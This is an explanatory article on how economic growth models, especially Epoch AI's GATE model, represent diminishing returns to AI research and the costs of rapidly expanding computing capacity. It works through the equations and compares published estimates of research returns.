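# Diminishing Returns to AI Research and the Costs of Rapid Computing Expansion in Economic Growth Models

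## How growth models turn AI spending into automation

Economic growth models of AI automation are systems of equations that relate spending on AI to the amount of work machines can do, and that work in turn to the size of the economy. Economists and AI forecasters use them to study how soon AI could take over tasks people are now paid to do, and how fast output would grow as it did. The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that research has diminishing returns, so each further improvement in chips or algorithms costs more than the one before. The second is that computing capacity has adjustment costs, meaning that it costs more to acquire quickly.

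Both assumptions appear in GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025 with an interactive simulator. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and growth instead of taking them as fixed trends. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts (what would follow if the inputs were right) and trusts their broad patterns more than their numbers.

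### Stocks, flows and production

Growth models track *stocks*, amounts that exist at a given moment, and *flows*, amounts that add to or drain a stock over a period. The chips in the world's data centres are a stock, and a year's deliveries are a flow. Modellers measure the compute stock in operations per year, which makes it look like a flow, but it is a stock because most of this year's capacity will still exist next year.

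*Depreciation* is the share of a stock that wears out or fails each year. Epoch AI sets it at 30% for computing hardware, against 6.5% for ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The 30% comes from a study of the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, an owner with 100 units of computing capacity has to buy about 30 a year to keep its capacity constant.

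A *production function* is a formula that turns inputs into output. GATE's, at its default settings, is

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}K^{0.35}$$

where $Y$ is world output (110 trillion dollars a year at the start), $K$ is ordinary capital, $T$ is labour of every kind, human and artificial, and $A$ is a constant for general productivity. The exponents are *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another, so 1% more capital yields 0.35% more output. Large changes need the full power. In an illustration from Epoch AI with an exponent of 0.5, four times the capital gives only twice the output, because $4^{0.5} = 2$.

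Labour in GATE is not a headcount. It combines a continuous range of tasks, and how well one task can stand in for another depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$: the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price moves by 1%. When $\sigma$ is above 1, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Below 1, the scarce input limits the total. The formula is

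$$T=\left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $T_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. Epoch AI's default for $\rho$ is −0.65, which puts $\sigma$ at about 0.6, inside the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that it takes from published estimates for whole economies.

To see how strong the bottleneck is, suppose $\rho$ is −0.5 and AI supplies unlimited labour on a third of the tasks. Total labour rises to only 2.25 times its original level, because labour on the other two thirds is unchanged. The gain is bigger if the displaced workers move to the tasks that still need people. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy (2023), lets them move, uses the same $\rho$, and calculates that automating half of all tasks would multiply output by between 2 and 8. The lower figure applies if AI only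 matches human output on its half, and the upper figure applies if AI labour there is unlimited. Under GATE's defaults, which set $\rho$ at −0.65, the upper figure falls to about 3 if ordinary capital is held fixed.

Most growth theory starts from *balanced growth*, a path on which output, capital and consumption grow at steady rates and keep their proportions. The United States has come fairly close to this. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Charles Jones (2002) put growth in output per person at 1.75% a year for 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% for 1950 to 1994. Automation pushes an economy off that path because labour no longer grows only with population (0.25% a year in GATE), and spending can also increase it. In its announcement of the model, Epoch AI (2025) reported simulated growth of roughly 6% to 60% a year while automation is under way, or 2 to 20 times the recent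 3%.

### A dollar's path through GATE

GATE has three modules, for compute, automation and production. AI investment enters the model through the compute module, where each dollar can go to one of three uses.

| Where the dollar goes | World spending at the start, per year | What it raises | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 200 billion dollars | Compute stock | Adjustment costs |
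| Hardware research | 100 billion dollars | Hardware efficiency | Diminishing returns |
| Software research | 5 billion dollars | Software efficiency | Diminishing returns |

These starting values are rough. For example, the software figure assumes 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, so it leaves out the computing time their experiments use.

The return on a dollar spent on chips is the easiest to calculate. Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025) uses the NVIDIA H100 as its benchmark, a chip that cost about 30,000 dollars and performs around $10^{15}$ operations a second. That is about $3\times10^{22}$ operations a year, or about $10^{18}$ a year for each dollar. The number of operations a year per dollar is called *hardware efficiency*, written $H$. Spending on hardware research raises $H$, so the next dollar spent on chips buys more computation.

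A dollar of software research raises *software efficiency*, $S$, the amount of AI capability that each operation yields. Epoch AI sets $S$ at 1 in 2025 and measures later progress against that. Multiplying the compute stock $Q$ by $S$ gives *effective compute*:

$$C = Q \times S$$

If algorithms improve until the same result takes half as many operations, $S$ doubles, and the model treats the change exactly as if the number of chips had doubled. Researchers whose work *GATE* draws on have measured this kind of progress and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. But representing all algorithmic progress as one number loses a good deal of information, because $S$ rises both when a technique reduces the computation needed for an existing ability and when it creates a new one. Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations.

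The automation module divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. More training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and the curve that links the two strongly affects projected dates. A system needs to be trained only once because it can then be copied any number of times, but every hour of running it uses more computation.

GATE counts running AI systems as "digital workers", dividing the computation available for a task by the amount needed to match one person at it. Epoch AI's default values for that amount range from $10^{15}$ effective operations a year for the easiest task to $10^{24}$ for the hardest. The model starts with about $10^{28}$ operations a year for running AI, enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only ten thousand on the hardest, even if AI were already able to do it. A system that can do a job may therefore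 still need too much computation to run in useful numbers, so effective compute has to keep growing after AI becomes able to do the job.

Digital workers then enter the production function alongside human workers, and output rises. A hypothetical planner, representing all investors, divides that output among consumption, ordinary capital and the three kinds of AI spending, and the cycle repeats with more money to spend.

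The model omits two things that bias its results in opposite directions. It holds general productivity, $A$, constant, so AI never speeds up research in medicine or materials. Epoch AI notes that including such progress would make growth faster. The model also lets digital workers replace people at every task without robots or other equipment, so it overstates how quickly physical work would be automated.

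### Better software reaches every chip, better hardware only new ones

The price of effective compute is $1/(H \times S)$ dollars per effective operation a year, so the same percentage gain in hardware efficiency ($H$) or software efficiency ($S$) lowers it equally. Only software gains improve the existing stock of compute, because a better algorithm can run on every installed chip as soon as it is ready, while a better chip design has to be built into new chips.

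Suppose the world starts a year with 100 units of capacity, loses 30 and installs 50, ending with 120. If hardware efficiency had doubled at the start of the year, the same money would have bought 100 new units (ignoring adjustment costs), for a total of 170. If software efficiency had doubled instead, all 120 units would have done twice as much work, equivalent to 240 units.

Hardware catches up as old chips retire and new ones outnumber them. How long this takes depends on the *gross addition rate*, $x$, which is the new capacity installed in a year as a share of the existing stock, before subtracting depreciation. If $x$ holds steady before a one-time jump in hardware efficiency, and spending then follows the path it would have taken anyway, half of the eventual gain arrives after $\ln 2/x$ years. When new capacity only replaces losses, $x$ is 30% and the wait is 2.3 years. When the stock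 doubles every year, $x$ is close to 100% and the wait is about eight months. The asymmetry is therefore large when building is slow and modest during a boom.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to a November item by Venkat Somala and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The computing capacity of those shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Most of the increase came from shipping more chips, and the rest came from a shift to more powerful ones, which raised capacity per chip by around a fifth. Only the buyers of that quarter's chips benefited from this per-chip gain, since it did not add capacity to TPUs already in use.

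*GATE* puts the whole process into one equation for the change in effective compute, valid as long as waste heat is not yet a limit:

$$\dot C = C\,\frac{\dot S}{S} \;-\; \delta C \;+\; I_q H S$$

A dot marks a rate of change over time, so $\dot S/S$ is the growth rate of software efficiency. This rate multiplies all of $C$ because software gains apply to the whole stock. Depreciation, $\delta$, also applies to the whole stock, at 30%. Hardware efficiency appears only in the final term, where it multiplies $I_q$, investment in new capacity.

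### Where the two brakes act

In the same equation, diminishing returns to research slow the growth of $S$ and $H$, since both depend on research. Adjustment costs reduce $I_q$, the part of hardware spending that becomes capacity, with the rest going to the premium for building quickly. When this premium keeps additions to the hardware stock small, it also delays the benefit of better chip designs, which enter the stock only through those additions. Software research avoids the premium, so a planner has reason to move money towards algorithms if building becomes very expensive. How much that helps depends on how quickly returns to research diminish.

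Going more slowly helps far more with the costs of rapid computing expansion than with diminishing returns to AI research. A planner who spreads construction over more years avoids much of the adjustment cost. Spreading out research saves some duplicated effort, but the remaining discoveries are still harder once researchers have made the easy ones.

The ideas of diminishing returns to research and costs of rapid expansion come from separate branches of economics. GATE's research equation comes from Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time predicted "scale effects", in which a larger research effort makes an economy grow permanently faster. Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), he pointed out that US growth rates had shown no large lasting changes. His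 alternative, known as semi-endogenous growth, kept research as the source of growth but made the long-run rate depend on factors set outside the model, such as population growth.

Economists added adjustment costs to investment theory in the 1960s to explain why firms change their capital gradually instead of all at once. The explanation from Eisner and Strotz, Lucas, Gould and others, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, was that changing the capital stock uses up output, and that this cost rises ever more steeply with the size of the change. Abel and Eberly (1994) credit Abel with showing, by the early 1980s, that a firm should keep investing until the cost of adjusting by one more unit equals the value of one more unit of installed capital.

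Davidson's 2023 model was the main forerunner of GATE. It combined effective compute with semi-endogenous research and task-by-task automation, and Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Davidson assumed, without modeling anyone's reasons for investing, that global spending on computation doubles about every three years once the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. He based this guess on chip-industry revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime. In GATE, a planner chooses how much to spend, up to the economy's entire output. That spending is limited by the household's wish to consume today and by how steeply the returns to research fall and the cost of fast construction rises.

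## Three reasons research spending buys less progress

In GATE, one equation determines how much progress a year of research buys. For software it is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S}=\theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda}\,\Lambda(S)$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency $S$, and $I$ is the money spent on software research that year. The constant $\theta$ sets the scale. In *GATE* it is 0.0307, the value at which the starting budget of 5 billion dollars produces the starting growth rate of 70% a year. Hardware efficiency follows the same equation with its own parameter values.

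Each of the other three factors reduces how much progress a given amount of spending buys. When $\lambda$ is below 1, people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work. When $\phi$ is above 0, progress slows because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. $\Lambda$ is a ceiling term that starts at 1 and falls to zero as $S$ nears the best any algorithm could achieve.

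### Duplicated work and the price of researchers

If two laboratories test the same idea in the same month, the second test adds little. Some research is also hard to divide among more people, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a policy paper, gives both as reasons why additional researchers contribute less. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, quadrupling the research input only doubles the speed of progress.

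Epoch AI bases its value of $\lambda$ loosely on Stockfish, a chess program, because the data on it were by far the best available. An earlier study of Stockfish put $\lambda$ at around 0.4 for human labour. Epoch AI uses the same figure for chip research without estimating it separately.

That 0.4 applies to labour, but $I$ in GATE is in dollars, and a hiring boom pushes up pay. Epoch AI therefore adds a price effect: 1% more spending obtains only 0.35% more research input. Doubling the budget then buys about 27% more research ($2^{0.35}\approx1.27$) at prices 57% higher. Multiplying the two elasticities gives the exponent on dollars:

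$$\lambda = 0.4\times0.35 = 0.14$$

With this value, doubling spending on software research raises growth from 70% a year to only about 77%, because $2^{0.14}\approx1.10$. Without duplication or the price effect, growth would double to 140%. With duplication alone, it would rise to 92%, and the price effect lowers that to 77%.

The price effect is the weaker of the two assumptions. GATE subtracts every research dollar from what households could otherwise consume, as if the whole amount were used up. But researchers can spend their higher pay, which is a cost to society only to the extent that it reflects useful work new recruits gave up elsewhere. GATE also holds 0.35 constant, although a shortage of researchers should ease as more people train. Epoch AI allows a wide range, from $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$ up to 1. Across that range, doubling the budget raises growth to between 73% and 140%.

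When $\lambda$ is low, spreading research spending over a longer period produces much more progress. Under the defaults, spending 10 billion dollars in a single year multiplies software efficiency by 1.77. Spending the same total over two years, at 5 billion a year, multiplies it by about 2.76.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Unlike duplication, which depends on this year's budget, the slowdown that $\phi$ measures depends on everything discovered so far. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have largely used up: removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

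Tadepalli writes the equation for absolute progress instead of percentage growth, which can look like a different theory:

$$\dot A=\delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $R$ is research output and $\delta$ is a constant. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives GATE's equation without the ceiling, with $\beta$ in place of $\phi$. The original equation gives absolute progress per year, while the divided one gives the percentage growth rate. GATE's default for $\phi$ in software works out to 0.112. At that value, doubling efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7% but raises absolute progress per year by 85%. Past discoveries help researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate steady.

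If $\phi$ were negative, past discoveries would help new research enough for growth to speed up with no increase in research. The history of computer chips suggests the opposite. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. By that measure, productivity in chip research had fallen steeply. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

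That fall could reflect difficulty, duplication or both. If $\lambda$ is below 1, growth per researcher declines simply because more people are working at once. An 18-fold increase in researchers with unchanged growth fits a $\lambda$ of 1 and some value of $\phi$, but it fits a $\lambda$ of 0.4 equally well if $\phi$ is also 0.4 times as large. We can therefore infer the ratio of the two exponents from a record of steady growth, but not either exponent alone.

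### The return to research

The ratio $\lambda/\phi$ is the return to research. To derive it, leave out the ceiling and ask when the growth rate stays constant. Spending pushes growth up through $I^{\lambda}$, and accumulated efficiency pulls it down through $S^{-\phi}$. If $g_I$ is the growth rate of spending and $g_S$ that of efficiency, the growth rate itself changes at the rate

$$\lambda g_I-\phi g_S$$

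Setting this to zero gives

$$g_S=\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,g_I$$

Growth slows if efficiency grows faster than this, because difficulty then rises faster than spending, and it picks up if efficiency grows more slowly. This is why population growth matters in Jones's semi-endogenous theory, where it limits $g_I$.

Epoch AI gives software a return of 1.25 and hardware a return of 5.2. At these returns, spending on software research has to grow by about 53% a year to sustain software growth of 70% a year, while spending on hardware research has to grow by less than 5% a year to sustain hardware growth of 27.5% a year, the model's starting rate.

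Efficiency growth can take well over a decade to reach its long-run rate. If spending on software research grows by 10% a year, the formula implies that efficiency growth will eventually settle at around 12 or 13%. But if growth starts at 70%, it is still about 48% after ten years, even with no further help, because a $\phi$ of 0.112 slows growth only gradually. A forecast for the next decade or two therefore depends heavily on the starting growth rate and on $\lambda$ and $\phi$ separately, so two models with the same return can give quite different forecasts.

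### What a tenfold gain costs

Suppose software efficiency has risen tenfold. Difficulty alone has cut the growth rate by a factor of $10^{0.112}\approx1.29$, from 70% to about 54%. To get back to 70%, the planner has to raise $I^{0.14}$ by the same factor, which means multiplying spending by

$$10^{0.112/0.14}=10^{0.8}\approx6.3$$

The ceiling makes this much worse. Its formula is

$$\Lambda(S)=\frac{\log S_{\max}-\log S}{\log S_{\max}-\log S_0}$$

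where $S_0$ is the starting efficiency and $S_{\max}$ is the maximum. Epoch AI sets the software maximum at 10,000 times the 2025 level, or four tenfold gains. After one of the four, $\Lambda$ is three quarters, and growth drops to about 41%. Making up for a lost quarter of growth takes $(4/3)^{1/0.14}\approx7.8$ times the spending, so the total is about 49 times. An original budget of 5 billion dollars a year would have to become almost 250 billion.

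With the budget frozen at 5 billion dollars, the tenfold gain takes a little over five years. Software progress in the model therefore continues for quite a while without extra money, but keeping up its original speed becomes extremely expensive.

The value of $\phi$ in this example differs between the documentation and the paper. The documentation lists a $\lambda$ of 0.14 and a return of 1.25, which imply the $\phi$ of 0.112 used above. *GATE* uses a $\phi$ of 0.32 for software, calculated before the price effect by dividing 0.4 by 1.25. Combined with a $\lambda$ of 0.14, that $\phi$ gives a return on a dollar of only about 0.44. The same discrepancy appears for hardware.

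| Source of $\phi$ | Return per dollar | Growth after a tenfold gain, same spending | Spending multiple to restore growth, no ceiling | Spending multiple to restore growth, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, documentation | 1.25 | 41% | 6.3 | 49 |
| Software, paper | 0.44 | 25% | 190 | 1,500 |
| Hardware, documentation | 5.2 | 21% | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| Hardware, paper | 1.8 | 18% | 3.5 | 17 |

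The paper's version is more coherent. Higher pay for researchers changes how much research a dollar buys, which $\lambda$ captures, but it should not change how hard the next discovery is, which $\phi$ measures. If the estimates of 1.25 and 5.2 describe the return on research input, as the paper's calculation assumes, the return on dollars must be lower. The documentation's pairing keeps the return at 1.25 only by making ideas much easier to find.

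### A return above 1 still means slowing progress

A return of 1.25 is compatible with diminishing returns. It means that if research input keeps growing by 1% a year, efficiency can keep growing by 1.25% a year. If research input stops growing ($g_I = 0$), the growth rate of efficiency falls gradually towards zero, however high the return is.

For example, suppose there is no duplication, so $\lambda$ is 1, and $\phi$ is 0.5, which gives a return of 2. Efficiency is then proportional to the square of total research to date, so each doubling of that total quadruples efficiency. Each doubling takes a team of constant size twice as long as the one before. After ten years of work, the team needs another ten for the next doubling and twenty for the one after. Efficiency grows at 20% a year in year ten and 10% in year twenty.

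Tadepalli also interprets the return as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. This interpretation holds when there is no duplication, or when research has been growing at a constant rate. If $\lambda$ is below 1 and the team stays the same size, efficiency doubles $1/\phi$ times, because spreading research over time avoids the duplication caused by doing more of it at once.

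A return of 1 is an important threshold only when efficiency gains feed back into research input, for example because AI systems do the research. Epoch AI obscures this condition when it describes a return below 1 as producing "decelerating progress even with increasing investment". If spending grows at a steady rate, a return of 0.5 still supports steady progress at half that rate.

### Scaling laws describe a different return

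Discussions of diminishing returns in AI often refer to scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation used to train a model and its performance. These laws also show diminishing returns, but to spending on training computation with the algorithm held fixed, whereas the research equation describes how fast algorithms improve.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the two separately in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate the response to training compute from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Their slope implies that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. With no research, each further 4.5 points therefore requires twice as much computation as the last. In GATE, this relationship belongs with the curve that links training to the share of tasks AI can do. Disappointing gains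 from larger training runs are evidence about that curve, not direct evidence about $\lambda$ or $\phi$.

The contributions of algorithms and training compute are harder to separate when measuring progress. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement left over after accounting for growth in training compute. This works if an algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but Cunningham and colleagues cite before-and-after comparisons in which pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms then add nothing once $A$ exceeds $T$. If reality is anything like this, some of the progress credited to research spending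 also required growing training runs, and research would achieve less if data centre construction stopped.

### Dollars, researchers or experiments

The equation needs a single measure of research input, and the choice affects every number above. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure suits fields where most of the budget goes to pay.

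Salaries may not be the main cost of AI research. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, they made up only about a third of the cost of training frontier models. By another, experiments took 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define research input as a combination of human researchers, computation for experiments, and computation for running AI systems that do research. Its growth rate is the average of the three inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. An equivalent method is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total spending. But they point out that no existing price index fits, because the price of computation falls quickly while wages do not.

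GATE measures research input in total dollars. *GATE* justifies this as a simplification that avoids tracking human and AI labour separately. Anyone who thinks human researchers are the bottleneck can lower $\lambda$ to reflect this.

Because of this simplification, a research dollar in GATE never buys more research input. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of a constant budget on salaries and two thirds on computation, and the computation a dollar buys grows by 27.5% a year, GATE's starting rate for hardware. If pay stays flat, the laboratory's real research input grows by about 18% a year. At a return of 1.25, that alone would sustain software growth of around 22% a year. GATE's equation instead treats the input as constant, so software progress fades.

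A serious objection to this calculation is that useful experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. In that case, cheaper computation goes into larger experiments instead of more of them, and real input grows more slowly than 18%. Cunningham and colleagues list this as an open question. They also say that attempts to measure how well researchers and experiments can replace each other have been inconclusive. If each is nearly useless without the other, no single total, in dollars or any other unit, describes research input well. Tadepalli avoids the problem by counting only the computation that runs AI researchers, but accepts that the resulting model cannot show whether a shortage of computation for experiments would hold back progress.

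### How much rests on the ceiling

Epoch AI bases the hardware ceiling on the physical limit to how much computation present chip technology could perform per unit of energy. Assuming electricity at a tenth of today's price, it calculates a ceiling of $10^{23}$ operations a year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value. The calculation uses the energy efficiency of low-precision, 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's own figure for 16-bit arithmetic would lower the ceiling to about $10^{22}$.

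Software has no comparable limit to start from. Epoch AI calls its value highly speculative and offers three rough arguments:

- A theoretical minimum for recognising images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, suggests that a leading system could have been trained with about $10^{10}$ times less computation.
- If training an AI system to do every task takes $10^{36}$ operations today, and a human brain performs $10^{24}$ in its first 30 years, there is room for a gain of $10^{12}$.
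- Algorithms have improved by a factor of about $10^4$ since 2014, and another $10^4$ seems more likely than not.

Epoch AI's default of 10,000 comes from the last of these. The number is cautious by Epoch AI's own reasoning, because if a further 10,000-fold gain is more likely than not, the ceiling is probably above 10,000.

The documentation gives a plausible range of 100 to $10^{12}$ for the ceiling. In the example of the tenfold gain, restoring growth takes 49 times the original spending at the default ceiling, about 890 times at a ceiling of 100, and about 12 times at $10^{12}$. The paper gives a different range, 50 to $10^8$, and lists the default as $10^4$ in one place and $10^5$ in another. At $10^5$, restoring growth takes 31 times the original spending.

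Recent measurements make the low end of the range for the software ceiling hard to defend. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that include a threefold gain per year for pretraining, and 3.5-fold and tenfold gains for the whole process of developing a model. At tenfold a year from the start of 2025, software would have reached a ceiling of 100 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI deliberately chose a slower starting rate of 70%, reasoning that progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on particular tests. A faster rate would bring software to any given ceiling sooner, so the guesses for the rate and the ceiling should be changed together.

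The shape of the ceiling term is also an assumption. $\Lambda$ starts to fall with the first improvement, when the limit is still thousands of times away, but a real limit might have no noticeable effect until researchers came close to it. The model may also count the same slowdown twice. If some algorithms were already nearing their limits in the years used to estimate $\phi$, those estimates include part of the effect, and $\Lambda$ adds it again.

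The components of an AI system probably reach their limits one at a time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. A kernel that already uses 50% of the chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. When a system needs two processes and its total computation is the sum of theirs, the one that has stopped improving comes to account for most of the total. If each accounts for half, eliminating one process's computation entirely only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would then come in spurts, fast while researchers work on a component with room to improve and slow once most of the remaining computation is elsewhere. GATE's smooth decline averages over these spurts, which matters little over decades but could mislead anyone who treats a few fast or slow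 years as evidence about the final limit.

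## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists infer the return to research, $\lambda/\phi$, by *growth accounting*, because they can't observe it directly. They measure how fast efficiency and research input each grew over some period, then divide the first growth rate by the second.

$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\approx\frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

For AI software, $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research input. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Both growth rates are continuous, so a quantity that triples every year grows at $\ln 3\approx1.10$. If research input doubles each year while efficiency quadruples, the return is $\ln 4/\ln 2=2$.

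The division is exact only on a balanced growth path, where efficiency grows at a constant rate. Off that path, the research equation without its ceiling gives

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}=\frac{\lambda}{\phi}-\frac{a}{\phi\,g_R}$$

where $a$ is the proportional rate at which efficiency growth is itself changing. The ratio understates the return while progress is speeding up and overstates it while progress is slowing down. The error is largest when $\phi$ is small. Suppose research input triples every year, efficiency growth picks up by about 10% a year, and the measured ratio is 1. The true return is then about 1.3 with the $\phi$ of 0.32 in *GATE*, and about 1.8 with the 0.112 in Epoch AI's documentation.

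Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical pace of algorithmic progress smooth enough for the ratio to work approximately. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that improvement in capabilities sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The only one of its four measures that showed no acceleration comes from a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on.

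### Adding up research input

In the definition of research input that Cunningham and colleagues use, the growth of each input counts in proportion to its share of spending, $S$:

$$g_R=S_Lg_L+S_Eg_E+S_Kg_K$$

$L$ stands for people, $E$ for experiments and $K$ for *inference*, the computation that runs AI systems doing research. Spending shares serve as weights because a laboratory that minimises its costs shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research. At that point, an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. If the laboratory misjudges how useful each input is, the shares still reflect its beliefs.

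Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Take 2.5-fold for staff, use chips as a stand-in for experiments, and give people a third of the budget:

$$\tfrac13\ln2.5+\tfrac23\ln3.3\approx1.10=\ln3$$

So total input roughly triples each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume without knowing the shares. But both growth rates are proxies. Headcounts include people who do no research, and a laboratory may expand its experiments faster or slower than the world adds chips.

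Spending on inference is harder to measure because outsiders have almost no data on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, and Cunningham and colleagues take this to imply much faster growth in research input. Their formula doesn't support that conclusion if the computation came out of experiments. Moving computation from one use to another changes neither total spending nor the price of an operation, so $g_R$ doesn't change.

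An operation of inference can now do more useful work because AI systems are better, but the formula leaves this out. When better AI systems speed up research, growth accounting includes the extra progress but not the extra input, so the estimated return is higher. This omission was harmless while AI did little of the research, but it is a real problem for data from 2026.

### Chips, chess and language models

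Hardware is the simplest case. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, it grows at a rate of 0.35 per year. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, a growth rate of 0.067 per year. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 5.2, the same as the hardware return that Davidson used in 2023 and GATE adopted.

That is a very high return for the field that economists often cite to show that ideas are getting harder to find. The two findings are compatible, because a field's research productivity can fall without its return being low. Research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18, but the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the same period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites the same work on agriculture and drug development, where steady progress also took substantially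 more researchers.

The figure of 5.2 also has a weakness, because it is based on transistors per chip, whereas GATE defines hardware efficiency as computation per dollar. If computation per dollar had grown at GATE's starting rate of 27.5% a year, the same growth in researchers would imply a return of only 3.6.

The software study with the best data is about chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated the return for Stockfish, an open-source program with a public development record, at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, according to Tadepalli. GATE's $\lambda$ of 0.4 also comes from chess, and together the two numbers imply a $\phi$ of 0.48. GATE instead pairs this $\lambda$ with a return of 1.25, which gives a $\phi$ of 0.32. If Epoch AI had used chess estimates for both numbers, difficulty in its model would rise 50% faster.

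Later studies estimated the return for AI itself, with Davidson and Houlden (2025) covering computer vision and Ho and Whitfill (2025) covering vision and language models. The table shows their results, as Tadepalli compiled them, alongside the two estimates from autumn 2026.

| Study | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
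| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | Not given |

Central estimates cluster around 1, and most ranges extend well below and well above it. Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1.

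Tadepalli's estimate depends on many choices. It measures research input by staff at frontier laboratories since late 2022, which grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.86 a year (about 2.4-fold). For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four sources. One source, given half the weight, is the fall in the computation needed to *run* a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) inferred this fall from the prices of models with downloadable weights and put it at 3.2-fold a year after removing hardware improvements. The other three sources are estimates of training efficiency and share the remaining weight. The weighted average growth rate is 0.92, so the estimated return is $0.92/0.86\approx1.07$.

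Changing only the definition of research input greatly alters that result. If input includes experiments as well as staff, it grows at a rate of 1.15 and the return drops to 0.8. If input is instead the research and engineering staff of the whole AI sector, which grows by only about 23% a year, the return is 4.4. The broader count is defensible because frontier laboratories also use ideas that other people publish, although how much they rely on those ideas is unknown.

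Cunningham and colleagues calculate their return of 1 as $\ln 3/\ln 3$. The numerator comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. With the denominator held fixed, the study's 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months gives returns from 1.7 down to 0.5.

The data also cover different periods. The language models in that study date from 2012 to 2023, but the tripling of research input occurred during the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If input only doubled each year over most of the earlier period, the return was closer to 1.6. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar mismatch between the staff figures, which begin in late 2022, and the inference prices, which cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

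### What counts as algorithmic progress

The estimated return depends even more on how progress is measured than on how research input is measured. The next table recomputes the return for each measure of progress that Cunningham and colleagues report, first with their growth in research input and then with Tadepalli's, which counts only staff.

| Measure of progress | Gain per year | Return if input triples yearly | Return if input is frontier staff |
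|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Pretraining, frontier-scale models | 2.5× | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Reaching GPT-2's pretraining loss, 2019–2026 | 2.55× | 0.85 | 1.09 |
| Pretraining, Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Whole development process, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.14 | 1.46 |
| Whole development process, higher estimate | 10× | 2.10 | 2.68 |

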